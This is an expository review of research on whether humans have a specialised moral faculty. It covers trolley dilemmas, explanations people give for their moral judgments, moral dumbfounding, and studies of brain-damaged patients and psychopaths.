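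The models give different results once enough lives are at stake. In Model B, the shove is still forbidden with seven people to save, when Frank's score is zero, but becomes permissible with eight, when his score rises to 1. Under Model A, the shove is forbidden even with 1,000 people to save.

So an extreme case can show which of two rules a person follows, but it may not show how many systems apply the rule. Suppose that in Model C, one system checks for harm used as a means, another compares the numbers of lives, and an act is permissible only if it passes both checks. Model C has two systems where Model A could have one, but the two models give the same verdict on every possible case, so nobody could tell them apart from verdicts alone.

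Real people also disagree with one another. Both models imply that nobody accepts Ned's act, yet slightly more than half of the Moral Sense Test's visitors did. We could let Model B's penalty for using someone as a means vary, so that it is below 4 for slightly more than half of people, or suppose that the same share of people lack Model A's rule about means. But either change implies that more than half would accept Frank's act too, and only 11 percent did, so both models also need a further assumption about pushing. A likelihood ratio calculated from the percentages would partly test these added assumptions.

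Cushman thinks the data count against a sharp rule like Model A's. When researchers isolate the means/side-effect distinction from pushing and other differences, it changes ratings on average by only about 0.3 points on a seven-point scale of wrongness. In Mikhail's grammar, the distinction can turn a permissible act into a forbidden one, whereas this effect looks more like a slight influence. However, the average would also be 0.3 if one person in ten changed their rating by three points and nobody else changed theirs. Researchers would need many judgments from each person to know whether most people follow a weak preference or a few follow a strict rule.

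### Shared emotions and shared problems

People can also agree because similar causes have acted on them, whether or not they have a moral faculty. Prinz explains this way why nearly every society forbids killing, and he explains rules about helping similarly. People do better in a group whose members help one another, but such a group attracts free riders, who take help and give none. Punishing free riders discourages them and teaches people to feel guilty when they don't help and angry when others don't. Prinz thinks these feelings are enough for a moral attitude.

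He expects that nearly everywhere, the rule against killing will be stronger than the rule about helping. A group suffers more when its members kill each other than when they don't go out of their way to help each other. People usually give up less by refraining from killing than by helping. And violence naturally causes fear and anger, so adults can easily teach children to feel strongly about it.

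Trolley cases set the two rules against each other. Frank's shove is a typical killing and easy to picture, so the rule against killing outweighs the other. Denise's act is a less typical killing. Prinz adds that groups have more reason to condemn someone who intends a death than someone who causes one as a side effect, because the first person is more dangerous. On this account, people in different societies could rank the cases in the same order because they have similar emotions and face similar problems of living together.

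Prinz calls these explanations "sketchy and tentative", and his explanation of why people accepted Oscar's act less often than Denise's is an example. He notes that the sentence introducing the victim has 20 words in Oscar's story and only 10 in Denise's, which may draw more attention to Oscar's victim. But Ned's victim gets only 16 words, and people accepted Ned's act less often than Oscar's, so Prinz has to explain that difference by how typical and how violent the killing is. With several factors to choose from, he could probably have explained a different ranking too. The suggestion about length is easy to test, though, by adding ten words to the sentence in Denise's story.

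### An elegant machine or a kludge

Philosophers were looking for unified principles behind moral judgments long before anyone compared morality with grammar. Stich (2006), in *Is Morality an Elegant Machine or a Kludge?*, traces the project back to Plato's *Republic*. Socrates asks Cephalus what justice is and objects to his answer with the case of a man who leaves his weapons with a friend and asks for them back when he is out of his mind. Stich thinks Socrates and Rawls both assume that such judgments come from a single, integrated body of information in the mind.

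Stich calls the modern version of this idea the elegant machine view. It holds that people make moral judgments using a set of rules that work smoothly together, and that important features of these rules are innate and evolved because they helped our ancestors survive and reproduce. The opposite view is that morality is a kludge, a clumsy assembly of parts that still does the job. It holds that moral judgments come from an assortment of mechanisms that often compete, that culture supplies much of the content of the rules, and that many central features of morality are evolutionary accidents. Stich suspects that the truth lies between the two but closer to the kludge.

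One of his reasons is Nichols's finding that ordinary people's intuitions about free choice and responsibility seem inconsistent. Nichols attributed this to a mixture of emotion, the ability to infer other people's mental states and more detached reasoning. A well-integrated set of rules should not produce such conflicts. But these conflicts are weaker evidence about the trolley cases, where the main judgments fit together fairly well.

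The kludge view has to explain why some moral rules are found everywhere. Stich answers with an "epidemiological" account of culture, which the anthropologist Dan Sperber pioneered and Nichols applied to morality. People who learn a rule from others have to work out what those others have in mind and then remember it. They make fewer mistakes with rules that are easier to notice and remember. Nichols studied etiquette over the last 500 years and found that rules against disgusting behaviour tended to survive. He argues that rules against causing suffering have a similar advantage, because seeing others suffer upsets most people.

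Even a small advantage in how reliably a rule is passed on can have a large effect over time. If a society keeps 99 percent of its rules against causing suffering each generation, and 95 percent of its other rules, then after 20 generations, or roughly 500 years, it would have about 82 percent of the rules about suffering but only about 36 percent of the others. Societies that started with very different rules could therefore end up with similar ones, even if nobody was born with any of them.

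This account still depends on an innate, or at least universal, tendency to find suffering upsetting. But Stich notes that this tendency probably existed before morality did. The rules also don't have to benefit the people who hold them, just as a virus doesn't have to benefit its host.

Biased transmission explains a widespread rule against hurting people better than it explains the means/side-effect distinction. Adults can state the rule, and they react strongly when a child breaks it. Few can state the distinction, so it is hard to see how they could pass it on in the same way. Children might infer the distinction from adults' examples, as Nichols has proposed, or it might come from how people understand actions in general.

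### What defenders of a faculty can say

Hauser and colleagues accept Mallon's distinction. They say they are looking for principles in people's heads, but that the first step is to find principles that describe people's judgments. This order is reasonable, since nobody can look for the mechanism behind a pattern before knowing the pattern. But surveying more people about more dilemmas will only improve the description, so finding the mechanism requires other methods.

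They also allow that the moral faculty may have separate parts, as the language faculty does. Brain damage can affect very specific parts of language, so that some patients make writing errors mainly in vowels and others mainly in consonants. If the moral faculty can have many parts, Mallon's contrast between one mechanism and a thousand matters less than it first seems. The parts would still make up a moral faculty if they served only morality, even if there were a thousand of them. A single mechanism that people also used for etiquette and travel plans would not be a moral faculty.

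Kürthy defends the faculty more directly, arguing that its supporters have rarely inferred that the mind contains a rule of double effect merely because the rule fits people's judgments. Susan Dwyer has warned against assuming that people represent moral principles explicitly, and Mikhail has said he was not concerned with how the mind implements double effect. This clears them of a crude mistake, but it also means that the success of double effect in predicting judgments cannot by itself be evidence for their faculty.

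Kürthy adds that Nichols deals with only one set of cases, so even if he is right about them, a moral faculty might produce other judgments. Nichols's account also includes a rule against killing, which seems as clear a moral principle as any. Nichols can reply that people follow such rules just as they follow rules of etiquette, but Kürthy points out that moral rules could still be a special class that a moral faculty produces. That is possible but needs evidence, and Nichols's theory could be true whether or not such a class exists.

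Nichols faces a more difficult problem with the system that weighs results. Most people would say that it is wrong to turn a trolley away from one person and kill five. Kürthy notes that a general ability to compare results would seem to show only that the act is a bad choice. Nichols needs to explain how the judgment that an act is a bad choice becomes a moral verdict.

Simplicity is a poor guide here for either side, because evolution often adapts old parts to new uses instead of producing the simplest design. Defenders of a faculty could argue that one system seems simpler than two. But Nichols explains the judgments with abilities that everybody agrees people have, because they also follow rules, recognise intentions and compare results outside morality. A moral faculty would be an additional system. Nichols's theory therefore may require less machinery in the mind as a whole, even though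 it has more parts at work in a moral judgment. Kürthy, who prefers Mikhail's theory, grants that "some vague notion of simplicity" might favour Nichols's, but gives this little weight.

### Evidence that could separate the models

Extreme cases are the easiest test. Researchers could ask about Frank's act with 5, 8, 50 and 1,000 people on the track. The numbers would make no difference if people followed Model A, but acceptance would rise gradually with the number of lives at stake if they followed Model B with different penalties. The results could help identify the rule, but they would not distinguish Model A from Model C.

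Interventions can reveal more about the number of systems. If people use one system to compare numbers of lives and another to check whether harm is used as a means, researchers should be able to disrupt one without affecting the other. For example, holding a string of digits in memory while judging might make people less sensitive to the number of lives saved without changing how they respond to harm used as a means. If it weakened both responses equally, the result would fit a single system better, although two systems might also both depend on memory.

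Prinz proposes changing people's emotions instead. If his theory is right, making one option more vivid or more violent should change how permissible it seems, and should change it less for psychopaths. Hauser and colleagues could accept this result and still defend a moral faculty, because they allow that emotion may affect how people understand an act before the faculty produces a judgment. To decide between the two explanations, researchers would also have to check whether changing people's emotions had changed their beliefs about what the agent intended or caused.

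Dissociations offer another way to find separate systems. If one patient with brain damage stopped distinguishing means from side effects but still cared how many people die, and another patient showed the reverse, that would be good evidence for two systems. It would not show that either system was specialised for morality unless the same patients could still reason normally about rules, intentions and results outside morality.

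Nonmoral tasks test for specialisation more directly. Kürthy describes an example based on an objection by the psychologist Emmanuel Dupoux and the philosopher Pierre Jacob. One person makes a fool of himself in order to become famous, and another becomes famous in a way that he knows will make him look foolish. If people think the first plan is less sensible, they are using something like double effect to give advice about self-interest. In one experiment, Cushman and Liane Young found that people consider it more intentional when a boat driver makes seaweed fall off the boat as a means to his goal than as a side effect. Cushman also reports preliminary, unpublished evidence that the distinction between means and side effects affects purely selfish choices, such as whether to smear oneself with animal feces to keep a hungry wolf away. Mikhail's moral rules do not predict this effect, because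 nobody in the story wrongs anyone.

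## What people's stated reasons show

Psychologists can also ask people to explain their moral judgments. If people distinguish means from side effects but cannot say that they do, the distinction may belong to an unconscious system, like the rule English speakers follow when they contract "is". Defenders of a moral faculty are therefore interested in bad explanations. Hauser and colleagues compare Kohlberg's reliance on children's explanations to asking a child why she can say "Frank is there" but not "Where Frank's?", and assuming she must be following a rule she can state.

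### Explaining the trolley judgments

On the Moral Sense Test, Hauser and colleagues asked people who had judged two cases differently to explain why in fewer than 150 words, with both stories in front of them. They analysed explanations from 597 people who had accepted Denise's act and rejected Frank's.

They scored the answers generously. They counted an explanation as sufficient if it correctly identified any factual difference between the stories and claimed that the judgments were based on it. People did not have to mention double effect. They could say that Frank's act was more personal or that he created a new danger, and even a difference as irrelevant as the agent's sex would have passed.

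People who gave insufficient explanations identified no factual difference between the two cases. Some wrote that their judgment was "a gut feeling" or that they didn't know how to explain it. Others said that death was inevitable in one case but not the other, without saying why. Others appealed to the numbers in Denise's case and to a prohibition in Frank's, such as the one against killing or "playing God". They did not explain why the numbers failed to justify Frank's act, or why the prohibition did not apply to Denise's.

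Only 30 percent of the 330 explanations the researchers analyzed were sufficient. They set aside another 267 that were blank or added something to the story, for example that a man's body could not stop a train. The success rate would be about 17 percent if all 267 were counted as failures and about 61 percent if they were all counted as successes. Among people who had read moral philosophy, 41 percent gave sufficient explanations, compared with 27 percent of those who had not. In Frank Marlowe's preliminary study, the Hadza also failed to give sufficient explanations for their judgments of the elephant cases.

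Denise's and Frank's cases differ in several ways, so people might have had trouble picking out the difference that mattered to them. Ned's and Oscar's cases are so closely matched that the difference should be easier to identify, yet only 3 of 23 usable explanations (13 percent) were sufficient. With so few people, the true figure could plausibly be from 2 to 34 percent.

The sample is small because hardly anyone judges these two cases differently in one sitting. Hauser and colleagues had to write to people who had seen only one case and ask them about the other, on average 20 weeks later. Of the 207 who replied, 68 rejected Ned's act and accepted Oscar's. The researchers set aside 45 of those 68 people's explanations.

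The long gap creates another problem because some of the 68 may have become more or less tolerant of such sacrifices over those months, in which case they had no principle to report. The researchers could have estimated how often this happened by counting people who accepted Ned's act and rejected Oscar's, the reverse of what double effect predicts. But they wrote only to people who had already rejected Ned's act or accepted Oscar's, so nobody could give that pair of answers.

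### Three principles, some easier to state than others

Cushman, Young and Hauser (2006), in *The Role of Conscious Reasoning and Intuition in Moral Judgment*, collected far more explanations of closely matched cases. In 17 of the study's 18 pairs of cases, people judged harm more severely when the agent acted, used the harm as a means or touched the victim. Cushman and colleagues call these the action, intention and contact principles.

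They wrote pairs of stories that differed in only one of these respects. For example, Evan pulls a lever that drops a man off a footbridge in front of a runaway boxcar, and the man's body slows the boxcar and saves five people. Jeff could pull a lever to keep the man from falling but doesn't. Frank pushes the man off. Dennis pulls a lever that sends the boxcar onto a side track and, as a side effect, drops the man in front of it. Comparing Evan with Jeff tests the action principle, comparing him with Frank tests the contact principle, and comparing him with Dennis tests the intention principle.

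The 332 participants, mostly from the United States, Canada and Britain, rated each act on a seven-point scale from forbidden to obligatory, then explained their ratings for up to five pairs that they had judged in line with a principle. The researchers analysed 526 explanations.

| What people did in their explanations | Action pairs | Intention pairs | Contact pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gave a sufficient reason | 81% | 32% | 60% |
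| Gave a reason that did not fit their own judgments | 6% | 16% | 10% |
| Said they were unsure how to explain | 5% | 22% | 4% |
| Denied that there was a moral difference | 2% | 17% | 13% |
| Said they had made a mistake, or added facts to the story | 10% | 29% | 32% |

The columns add up to more than 100 percent because one explanation could fall into several categories. Of the sufficient explanations, 95 percent named the principle in question. The gaps between principles remained after the researchers allowed for how differently people had rated the two acts, so a smaller difference in ratings does not fully explain why people did badly on the intention pairs.

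Some people said they had clicked the wrong button or had assumed something that was not in the story. If all these explanations were honest, they should have been equally common for every principle. But people gave them for about 9 percent of the intention and contact pairs and 5 percent of the action pairs. Cushman and colleagues infer that some people invented these explanations because they could not otherwise account for their judgments. Hauser and colleagues suspect that people did the same on the Moral Sense Test. If so, many of the explanations that the researchers set aside were really failures to account for a judgment.

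The answers about physical contact are the most revealing. Most people could say that touching the victim had affected their judgment, but some then rejected it as a reason. One participant admitted being "fooled by the line-pulling seeming more passive than the man-pushing". Cushman and colleagues suggest that such people judged intuitively, worked out afterwards what had swayed them, and decided that it was morally irrelevant. This is plausible, because someone who had consciously reasoned from a rule about touching would be unlikely to reject it so soon afterwards.

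The 81 percent who stated the action principle may also have worked it out after making their judgments, rather than consciously using it to make them. Cushman and colleagues acknowledge that their method is better at ruling out conscious reasoning than at confirming it.

### Why uneven access is awkward for a moral grammar

If a single unconscious system applied all three principles, people should find all three about equally hard to state. Cushman and colleagues conclude that several systems contribute to moral judgment, and contrast this with Mikhail's proposal that one mechanism applies such principles. But Hauser and colleagues, in their reply to Mallon and Prinz, use the same evidence to argue that the moral faculty may have separate parts, some open to conscious reflection and some not.

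That is possible, but it makes people's explanations weaker evidence for the faculty. People's inability to state a principle was supposed to be a sign that it belonged to a moral grammar. If the grammar can also contain principles that most people state easily, then whether people can state a principle is little evidence either way about whether such a grammar exists.

Cushman and colleagues mention the simpler explanation that contact may be easier to notice than intention. A shove is easy to picture, but to recognise that a harm is a means, people have to see that the plan depends on it. Whether people can state a distinction would then depend on how obvious it is, whatever kind of system responds to it. That system need not be a moral one, since Cushman and Young (2011) found that the means/side-effect distinction also affects nonmoral judgments.

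### Julie and Mark

Jonathan Haidt uses people's failure to explain their moral judgments as evidence for a different theory, in which feelings produce those judgments. His best-known example is a story about Julie and Mark, a brother and sister who decide to have sex once while travelling in France during a college vacation. They use two forms of contraception, enjoy the sex, keep it secret and feel closer afterwards.

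In an unpublished study from 2000, Haidt, Fredrik Björklund and Scott Murphy put this story to students and challenged their reasons for objecting. If a student mentioned birth defects, the interviewer could point out that the siblings had used contraception. Stanley et al. (2019) report that 20 percent of the students initially said the siblings' behaviour was OK, and only 32 percent did by the end. Haidt and his co-authors called this moral dumbfounding, "the stubborn and puzzled maintenance of a moral judgment without supporting reasons".

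In *The curious tale of Julie and Mark*, Royzman, Kim and Leeman (2015) argue that most people do have a reason, because they do not believe that the siblings will be fine. The researchers asked 24 students to rate how believable parts of the story were, from 0 to 100. The students found it believable that Julie and Mark would keep their secret (83 on average), but not that their relationship would be unharmed (25) or that there would be no bad consequences for them or those close to them (20).

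Royzman and colleagues then interviewed 28 other students in much the same way as Haidt had. Of the 21 who disapproved, 19 heard the interviewer insist that no harm had occurred or would occur, and none of them changed their verdict. But the average number of reasons the disapproving students gave fell from about two to 0.3, and 15 of them said at some point that they had no strong reason and just felt it was wrong. They seemed dumbfounded, but when the interviewer asked what they actually believed, all 21 said they could not accept that there would be no bad consequences. Most of those who explained the inconsistency said they had felt pressured, or had thought they were supposed to answer as if no harm were possible.

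In a third study, with 53 students, Royzman and colleagues looked for people who had no such reason to disapprove. Fourteen students accepted both that the siblings would come to no harm and that breaking a moral norm for fun is wrong only if it harms someone. Four of the 14 had nonetheless said that what the siblings did was not OK. In interviews, one changed her verdict, another gave up the principle about harm, and a third explained that he had only been reporting the prevailing norm. The fourth admitted that his answers conflicted but would not change any of them. Royzman and colleagues put the rate of dumbfounding at 1 in 53, though only the 14 could have qualified as dumbfounded.

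*Reasons or rationalizations* (2020) disputes this way of counting. People who endorse a reason may not have used it, because they might accept it only after reaching their verdict. Someone who condemns Julie and Mark because they might get hurt should also have doubts about other risky things that people choose to do together. In the paper's experiments, few participants consistently stated, endorsed and applied reasons based on harm, and some again seemed dumbfounded. Royzman and colleagues had allowed that people might infer the harm from the wrongness, but argued that such people still sincerely believe in the harm and so have reasons. This may be a fair defence of the students' rationality, but it does not show what caused their judgments.

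Distracting people while they explain themselves might help to show this. *Moral Dumbfounding*, a set of notes on the research, quotes a 2008 report by Haidt and Björklund that an attention task made people more dumbfounded but did not change their judgments. In a preregistered study, *Cognitive Load Can Reduce Reason-Giving in a Moral Dumbfounding Task*, McHugh, McGann and colleagues (2023) found that mental load can make people less likely to give reasons. If people reached their verdicts by reasoning on the spot, a distraction that interfered with reasoning should have affected the verdicts too. But most adults made up their minds about incest long before the experiment, possibly for reasons they have since forgotten.

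Some people may also struggle to explain why an act is wrong because they are objecting to what it suggests about the person's character. Uhlmann and Zhu found that people were less likely to be dumbfounded when asked to justify their opinion of a person who had done something harmless but offensive than when asked to justify their opinion of the act.

### Mallon's dilemma

Mallon argues that people's explanations cannot support the claim that there is a single moral faculty, whether or not the explanations are accurate. If people make up their reasons after judging, those reasons are not evidence of what caused the judgment. Fiery Cushman, in *Rationalization is rational*, describes people as rationalizing when they have already acted and then concoct beliefs or desires that would have made the action rational.

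Now suppose people have some insight into the real causes of their judgments. Many cited the numbers in Denise's case and a prohibition in Frank's, and did not reconcile the two. We would expect this if Nichols is right that one system weighs results and another checks rules.

The first half of the argument is right about the reasons people give, but defenders of a moral faculty rely mostly on people's failure to give good ones. That failure is some evidence about mechanisms, because it suggests people did not consciously apply the principle. But it doesn't show how many systems were involved, or whether any of them is specific to morality.

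The second half is weaker, because people who had no idea why they judged as they did might also fall back on familiar phrases like "the lesser of two evils". A mixture of reasons therefore need not reflect a mixture of systems. Some explanations may also be accurate and others not. People have little motive to invent a reason they consider bad, so those who admitted that physical contact had swayed them were probably right.

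### Simple rules that people can state

Prinz doubts that people's explanations were as bad as the scores suggest. He thinks moral rules may be simple injunctions, such as that it is horrible to kill someone intentionally, that it is pretty bad to let someone die, and that people have special obligations to those close to them. Most people can state rules like these. If these are the rules people actually use, someone who condemns Frank "because killing is wrong" has given the real reason, even though Hauser and colleagues would have scored it as insufficient. In a note to their chapter, Hauser and colleagues concede that such a person may see Frank as clearly killing someone and Denise as doing something that doesn't count as killing, but they did not ask people what they had meant.

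To explain why people excuse Denise, Prinz must also assume that hers is a less typical killing. Few people could say exactly what makes it less typical, but they have the same trouble with ordinary concepts. Someone may be sure that a chair is furniture and unsure about a rug, yet be unable to say what separates furniture from other things. Researchers could test Prinz's explanation by asking people whether Denise, Ned, Oscar and Frank each "killed" the man, and checking whether the answers predict their moral judgments.

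### Intuition without a moral faculty

People's difficulty in explaining their moral judgments is good evidence that they often judge by intuition, but not that they have a moral faculty. People are just as bad at explaining many things they do with general-purpose abilities, such as telling whether a friend is annoyed.

McHugh, McGann and colleagues (2021), in *Moral judgment as categorization (MJAC)*, show how a general-purpose ability could leave people dumbfounded. They think people learn to classify acts as right or wrong much as frequent travellers learn what belongs in a suitcase. With enough repetition, the classification becomes automatic. People usually learn reasons too, from hearing others argue about whether an act is wrong, but they seldom hear arguments about taboo acts. When somebody petitioned the Scottish Parliament to legalise incest, the responsible committee dismissed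 the petition without discussing it. People can therefore become certain that incest is wrong with almost no practice at saying why.

This could also help explain why the action principle is so much easier to state than the intention principle. People often argue about whether letting someone die is as bad as killing them, as in debates about euthanasia, but outside philosophy and law they rarely discuss means and side effects. If practice explains the difference, hearing such discussions should improve people's explanations even when it doesn't change their judgments. People who had read moral philosophy did give better explanations, which fits this prediction, but they may already have been good at explaining themselves.

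Thinking about reasons can also change the judgments. *Reflective reasoning enhances norm sensitivity in moral dilemmas* (Kara-Yakoubian, 2025) reports on a study in which thinking about the reasons for their choices made people more sensitive to moral norms. Their sensitivity to consequences and their preference for acting or not acting stayed the same. Researchers studying intuitive judgments should therefore collect all the judgments before asking for explanations, as Cushman and colleagues did.

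## Whether moral judgment can be damaged on its own

A system used only for moral judgment could break down while the rest of the mind went on working. Hauser and colleagues expect damage to a moral faculty to cause this kind of selective deficit, as damage to the language faculty does. Studies of patients with brain damage can therefore test whether moral judgment has its own specialised system in a way that surveys of healthy people can't.

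### The pattern to look for

Aphasia is the loss of language after brain damage, usually from a stroke. Some people with severe aphasia cannot use word order to tell who is pushing whom in "The boy pushes the girl". Yet a few of them can still do arithmetic, or work out that another person holds a false belief. This suggests that grammar depends on something that arithmetic and reasoning about other people's beliefs do not require.

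Another possible explanation is that grammar is harder than arithmetic, so mild damage to some general ability affects grammar first. Neuropsychologists therefore look for patients with the opposite problem, such as people who speak normally after a stroke but can no longer do sums. Difficulty can't explain both kinds of patient, because grammar would have to be both harder and easier than arithmetic. A pair of results like this is called a double dissociation.

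A double dissociation is evidence that two abilities depend on partly separate mechanisms, but not that either is innate. A stroke can take away a learned ability such as reading, and it could take away a learned moral faculty too.

To support a moral faculty, a patient would need to show roughly this pattern:

| Ability | Example of a test | Expected result |
|---|---|---|
| Moral judgment | May Frank shove the man? | Lost or erratic |
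| Describing acts | What does Frank do, and what happens because of it? | Normal |
| Mind-reading | What is Frank trying to achieve, and what does he believe? | Normal |
| Emotion | Does the patient feel guilt, sympathy and distress? | Normal |
| General reasoning | Which of two travel plans is quicker and cheaper? | Normal |
| Other rules | Is this move legal in chess? Is it rude to arrive late? | Normal |

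A patient who had lost only her moral judgment could explain that Frank deliberately pushes a man off a bridge, that the man's body stops the trolley, and that the man dies without having agreed to it. The story would upset her. But she could not say whether Frank may do it, or her answers would follow no pattern across cases. She might still recite "killing is wrong" from memory, so psychologists would have to test her on unfamiliar cases. To complete the double dissociation, they would also need a patient who judges moral cases normally but cannot apply the rules of chess or etiquette.

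In his commentary on Hauser and colleagues, Prinz wrote that he knew of no clinical case in which morality was impaired without other impairments, most notably of emotion. Mallon agreed. Most research since then has been on psychopaths and patients with damage to the ventromedial prefrontal cortex.

### Six patients with blunted emotions

People need the ventromedial prefrontal cortex, an area low in the middle of the front of the brain, for normal emotions, especially social ones such as guilt and compassion. In *Damage to the prefrontal cortex increases utilitarian moral judgements*, Koenigs, Young and colleagues (2007) tested six patients who had suffered damage to this area on both sides of the brain as adults. The cause was a ruptured aneurysm in four cases and surgery to remove a tumour in two. The patients had little empathy, embarrassment or guilt, and their skin did not show the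 usual response to disturbing pictures. They had normal intelligence and, with a few exceptions, normal scores on tests of memory and mental flexibility. The researchers compared them with 12 healthy people and 12 patients with brain damage outside the areas thought to be important for emotion.

Everyone read 50 scenarios and answered a yes-or-no question about each, in the form "Would you … in order to …?" Eighteen scenarios had nothing to do with morality, 11 were "impersonal" moral dilemmas such as Denise's switch, and 21 were "personal" ones such as Frank's shove. Ten other people had rated how emotional the proposed actions were on a seven-point scale, giving the personal ones an average of 5.9 and the impersonal ones 3.0.

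The three groups did not differ reliably on the nonmoral scenarios or the impersonal dilemmas. On the personal dilemmas, the ventromedial patients' odds of saying yes were 2.8 times those of the healthy group and 3.3 times those of the other patients.

Koenigs and colleagues then divided the personal dilemmas by how hard they were. In eight "low-conflict" cases, such as abandoning a baby to avoid caring for it, the comparison groups almost unanimously said they would not do it, and so did all the ventromedial patients. The patients differed from the comparison groups only in the 13 "high-conflict" cases, such as smothering a baby to save a number of people. In each of these, a larger share of the ventromedial patients said yes than of either comparison group, and their odds of saying yes were 4.7 times those of the healthy group. For example, if healthy people said yes 40 percent of the time,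 the patients would say yes about 76 percent of the time.

This result is a problem for the strong form of the Rawlsian model, in which judgments should survive the loss of emotion. But emotion alone cannot explain it either, because people had rated the low-conflict cases about as emotional as the high-conflict ones. Koenigs and colleagues suggest that the patients still know the ordinary rules against hurting people and in favour of helping as many as possible. When a parent wants to abandon a baby for convenience, neither rule supports the act, so knowing the rules is enough to reject it. When smothering the baby would save several lives, the rules conflict, and most people reject the act because it horrifies them. The patients feel less horror, so they more often approve of smothering the baby to save the others.

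Cima, Tonnaer and Hauser (2010), in *Psychopaths know right from wrong but don't care*, propose instead that emotion might affect how bad an act seems, while something else determines whether it seems bad at all. The patients would then agree with everyone else that smothering the baby is bad, but consider it less bad. A moral faculty could still exist under this explanation, which a yes-or-no question cannot rule out. Ratings on a scale would be more informative, particularly for acts that the patients still reject.

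The question also asked people what they would do rather than what is permissible. People sometimes say they would make a sacrifice that they do not consider permissible. The patients may therefore have differed from other people in what they were willing to do, whether or not they also differed in their moral judgments.

The six patients show nearly the reverse of the pattern in the table. They had lost much of their social emotion, but most of their answers to moral questions were normal. The lost emotion is an obvious explanation for the answers that did change.

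### Later studies of brain damage

Other researchers have found the same shift toward sacrificing one person to save several. *Reduced empathic concern leads to utilitarian moral judgments in trait alexithymia* lists studies that found it after ventromedial damage, after injuries to the frontal lobes and in a form of dementia that affects the same part of the brain. *Practical Implications of Empirically Studying Moral Decision-Making* describes evidence that links the shift to emotion more directly. The more strongly healthy people's skin responded to such dilemmas, the less likely they were to endorse the sacrifice. Ventromedial patients showed no such response before endorsing it.

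Blunted emotion is still too simple a description of what these patients have lost. In the ultimatum game, one player proposes how to split some money, and if the other refuses, neither gets anything. Ventromedial patients refuse unfair offers more often than other people, apparently because they get angrier. Koenigs and colleagues suggest that the patients feel too little concern for others but also control their frustration badly. That may be right, but it makes the patients' judgments in new cases harder to predict. *The role of social cognition in decision making* points out that players of the game win or lose real money, whereas nobody acts on an answer to a trolley problem. Hu and Jiang (2014), in *An emotion regulation role of ventromedial prefrontal cortex in moral judgment*, still described the precise function of the area as "underspecified".

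The patients' judgments are also abnormal outside the difficult dilemmas. *Comparing and Contrasting the Cognitive Effects of Hippocampal and Ventromedial Prefrontal Cortex*, a review of lesion studies, reports that these patients tend to judge acts by their results and neglect the agent's intentions, so they misjudge both accidents and failed attempts to do harm. The review suggests that they have trouble with anything they are not currently perceiving, such as a future consequence or another person's intention. A problem this general would affect much more than morality.

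Damage to the hippocampus, a part of the brain best known for its role in memory, also changes people's answers to the dilemmas. In *Hippocampal Damage Increases Deontological Responses during Moral Decision Making*, McCormick, Rosenthal and colleagues (2016) found that patients with damage to the hippocampus on both sides approved of sacrificing one person for several less often than healthy people did. The patients' skin responses also showed more emotional arousal.

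Hippocampal and ventromedial patients depart from normal in opposite directions on the same task. This is not a double dissociation, which requires two tasks, with each group failing the one that the other can do. The comparison suggests that memory and emotion both affect how people respond to a dilemma, and Hauser and colleagues had named memory as an ability that supports moral judgment without belonging to the moral faculty. Unusual moral judgments after brain damage therefore do not by themselves show that the damage affected a moral faculty.

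### Psychopaths

Psychopathy is a personality disorder whose features include shallow emotions, a lack of guilt and empathy, and impulsive, antisocial behaviour. This behaviour doesn't establish that psychopaths lack a moral faculty, because someone can know that an act is wrong and do it anyway. Psychologists therefore have to test psychopaths' moral judgments separately.

An influential 1995 study by the psychologist James Blair seemed to show a deficit in moral judgment. Blair tested patients in psychiatric hospitals whom the law classed as having a psychopathic disorder. *Morality, Risk-Taking and Psychopathic Tendencies* reports that they struggled to distinguish moral transgressions from conventional ones. For example, according to Cima and colleagues, adult psychopaths typically judge hitting a waiter for no reason and wearing pyjamas to a restaurant to be equally forbidden.

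It isn't clear what this result means. Cima and colleagues point out that the scenarios were designed for children, and that adult psychopaths seem to call nearly everything forbidden while juvenile psychopaths call most things permissible. It is hard to see why one emotional deficit would cause both errors. Adults in custody may also condemn everything because they want to seem reformed. And the test may not measure moral understanding at all. One of its criteria is that no authority can waive a moral rule, but *Psychopaths and blame* notes that boxers waive their right not to be punched, and concludes that the task cannot serve as a test for morality as such.

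Aharoni and colleagues (2012), in *Can psychopathic offenders discern moral wrongs?*, gave 109 prisoners a forced-choice version of the task, which made it harder to answer strategically. The prisoners' total psychopathy scores did not predict how well they distinguished the two kinds of transgression. Some narrower components of psychopathy helped explain their performance, as did variables unrelated to psychopathy. So particular traits may be linked to a deficit, but Blair's result does not seem to hold for psychopathy as a whole.

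Cima and colleagues used moral dilemmas instead. They compared 14 psychopaths at a Dutch forensic hospital with 23 other offenders there and 35 healthy men. In a separate stress test, levels of the hormone cortisol rose in the other two groups but not reliably in the psychopaths. The men then answered 21 of the dilemmas that Koenigs and colleagues had used. All three groups said yes more often to impersonal dilemmas than to personal ones, and the groups did not differ significantly on either kind.

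Their title says that psychopaths know right from wrong but don't care. If so, psychopaths are some of the best evidence that moral judgment can survive without normal emotion, as the strong form of the Rawlsian model predicts. But 14 people are too few to show that psychopaths judge just as others do. In eight of the 11 dilemmas where harming one person would benefit others, the psychopaths said yes more often than the other groups, and in four of those eight the gap was between 20 and 40 percentage points. Cima and colleagues also asked "Would you …?", so their results are about what people say they would do.

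Later results are mixed. *High levels of psychopathic traits alters moral choice but not moral judgment* cites four studies in which psychopathy made no difference to answers and three in which it was associated with greater willingness to sacrifice one person for many. As its title indicates, the result may depend on whether researchers ask for a choice or a judgment. Young, Koenigs and colleagues (2012) found no consistent deficit in earlier research on psychopaths' explicit moral judgments. *Rational, emotional, or both?* describes a meta-analysis by Marshall and colleagues that found only a small relationship between psychopathic traits and unusual moral judgments.

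Psychopaths might also know what other people consider wrong without agreeing, so a psychopath who gives the usual answer to a dilemma may only be reporting what others think. *Beyond Trolleyology* describes an online study that asked some participants whether they personally found an act acceptable and others whether society would. The results suggested that people high in psychopathy differ both in their own standards and in their understanding of society's.

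Even people who sincerely give normal answers may reach them in an unusual way. Cima and colleagues cite brain scans in which psychopaths judged the same dilemmas as other people did but showed different brain activity. They had less activity in the amygdala, which helps to process fear and other negative emotions, and more in an area of the prefrontal cortex used for deliberate reasoning. The psychopaths may have reasoned their way to judgments that other people reach by feeling. If people can compensate like this, brain damage could be hard to detect from their judgments alone.

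Even if psychopaths do have a real moral deficit, it would not be selective. Prinz notes that their emotions are flat in general, that they are bad at recognising emotion in faces and voices, and that they have trouble controlling impulses, which leads to mistakes even on maze puzzles. He thinks children learn moral rules by feeling sad when they are punished and by copying adults' anger. If he is right, a general emotional deficit would damage their moral judgment even if there were no moral faculty.

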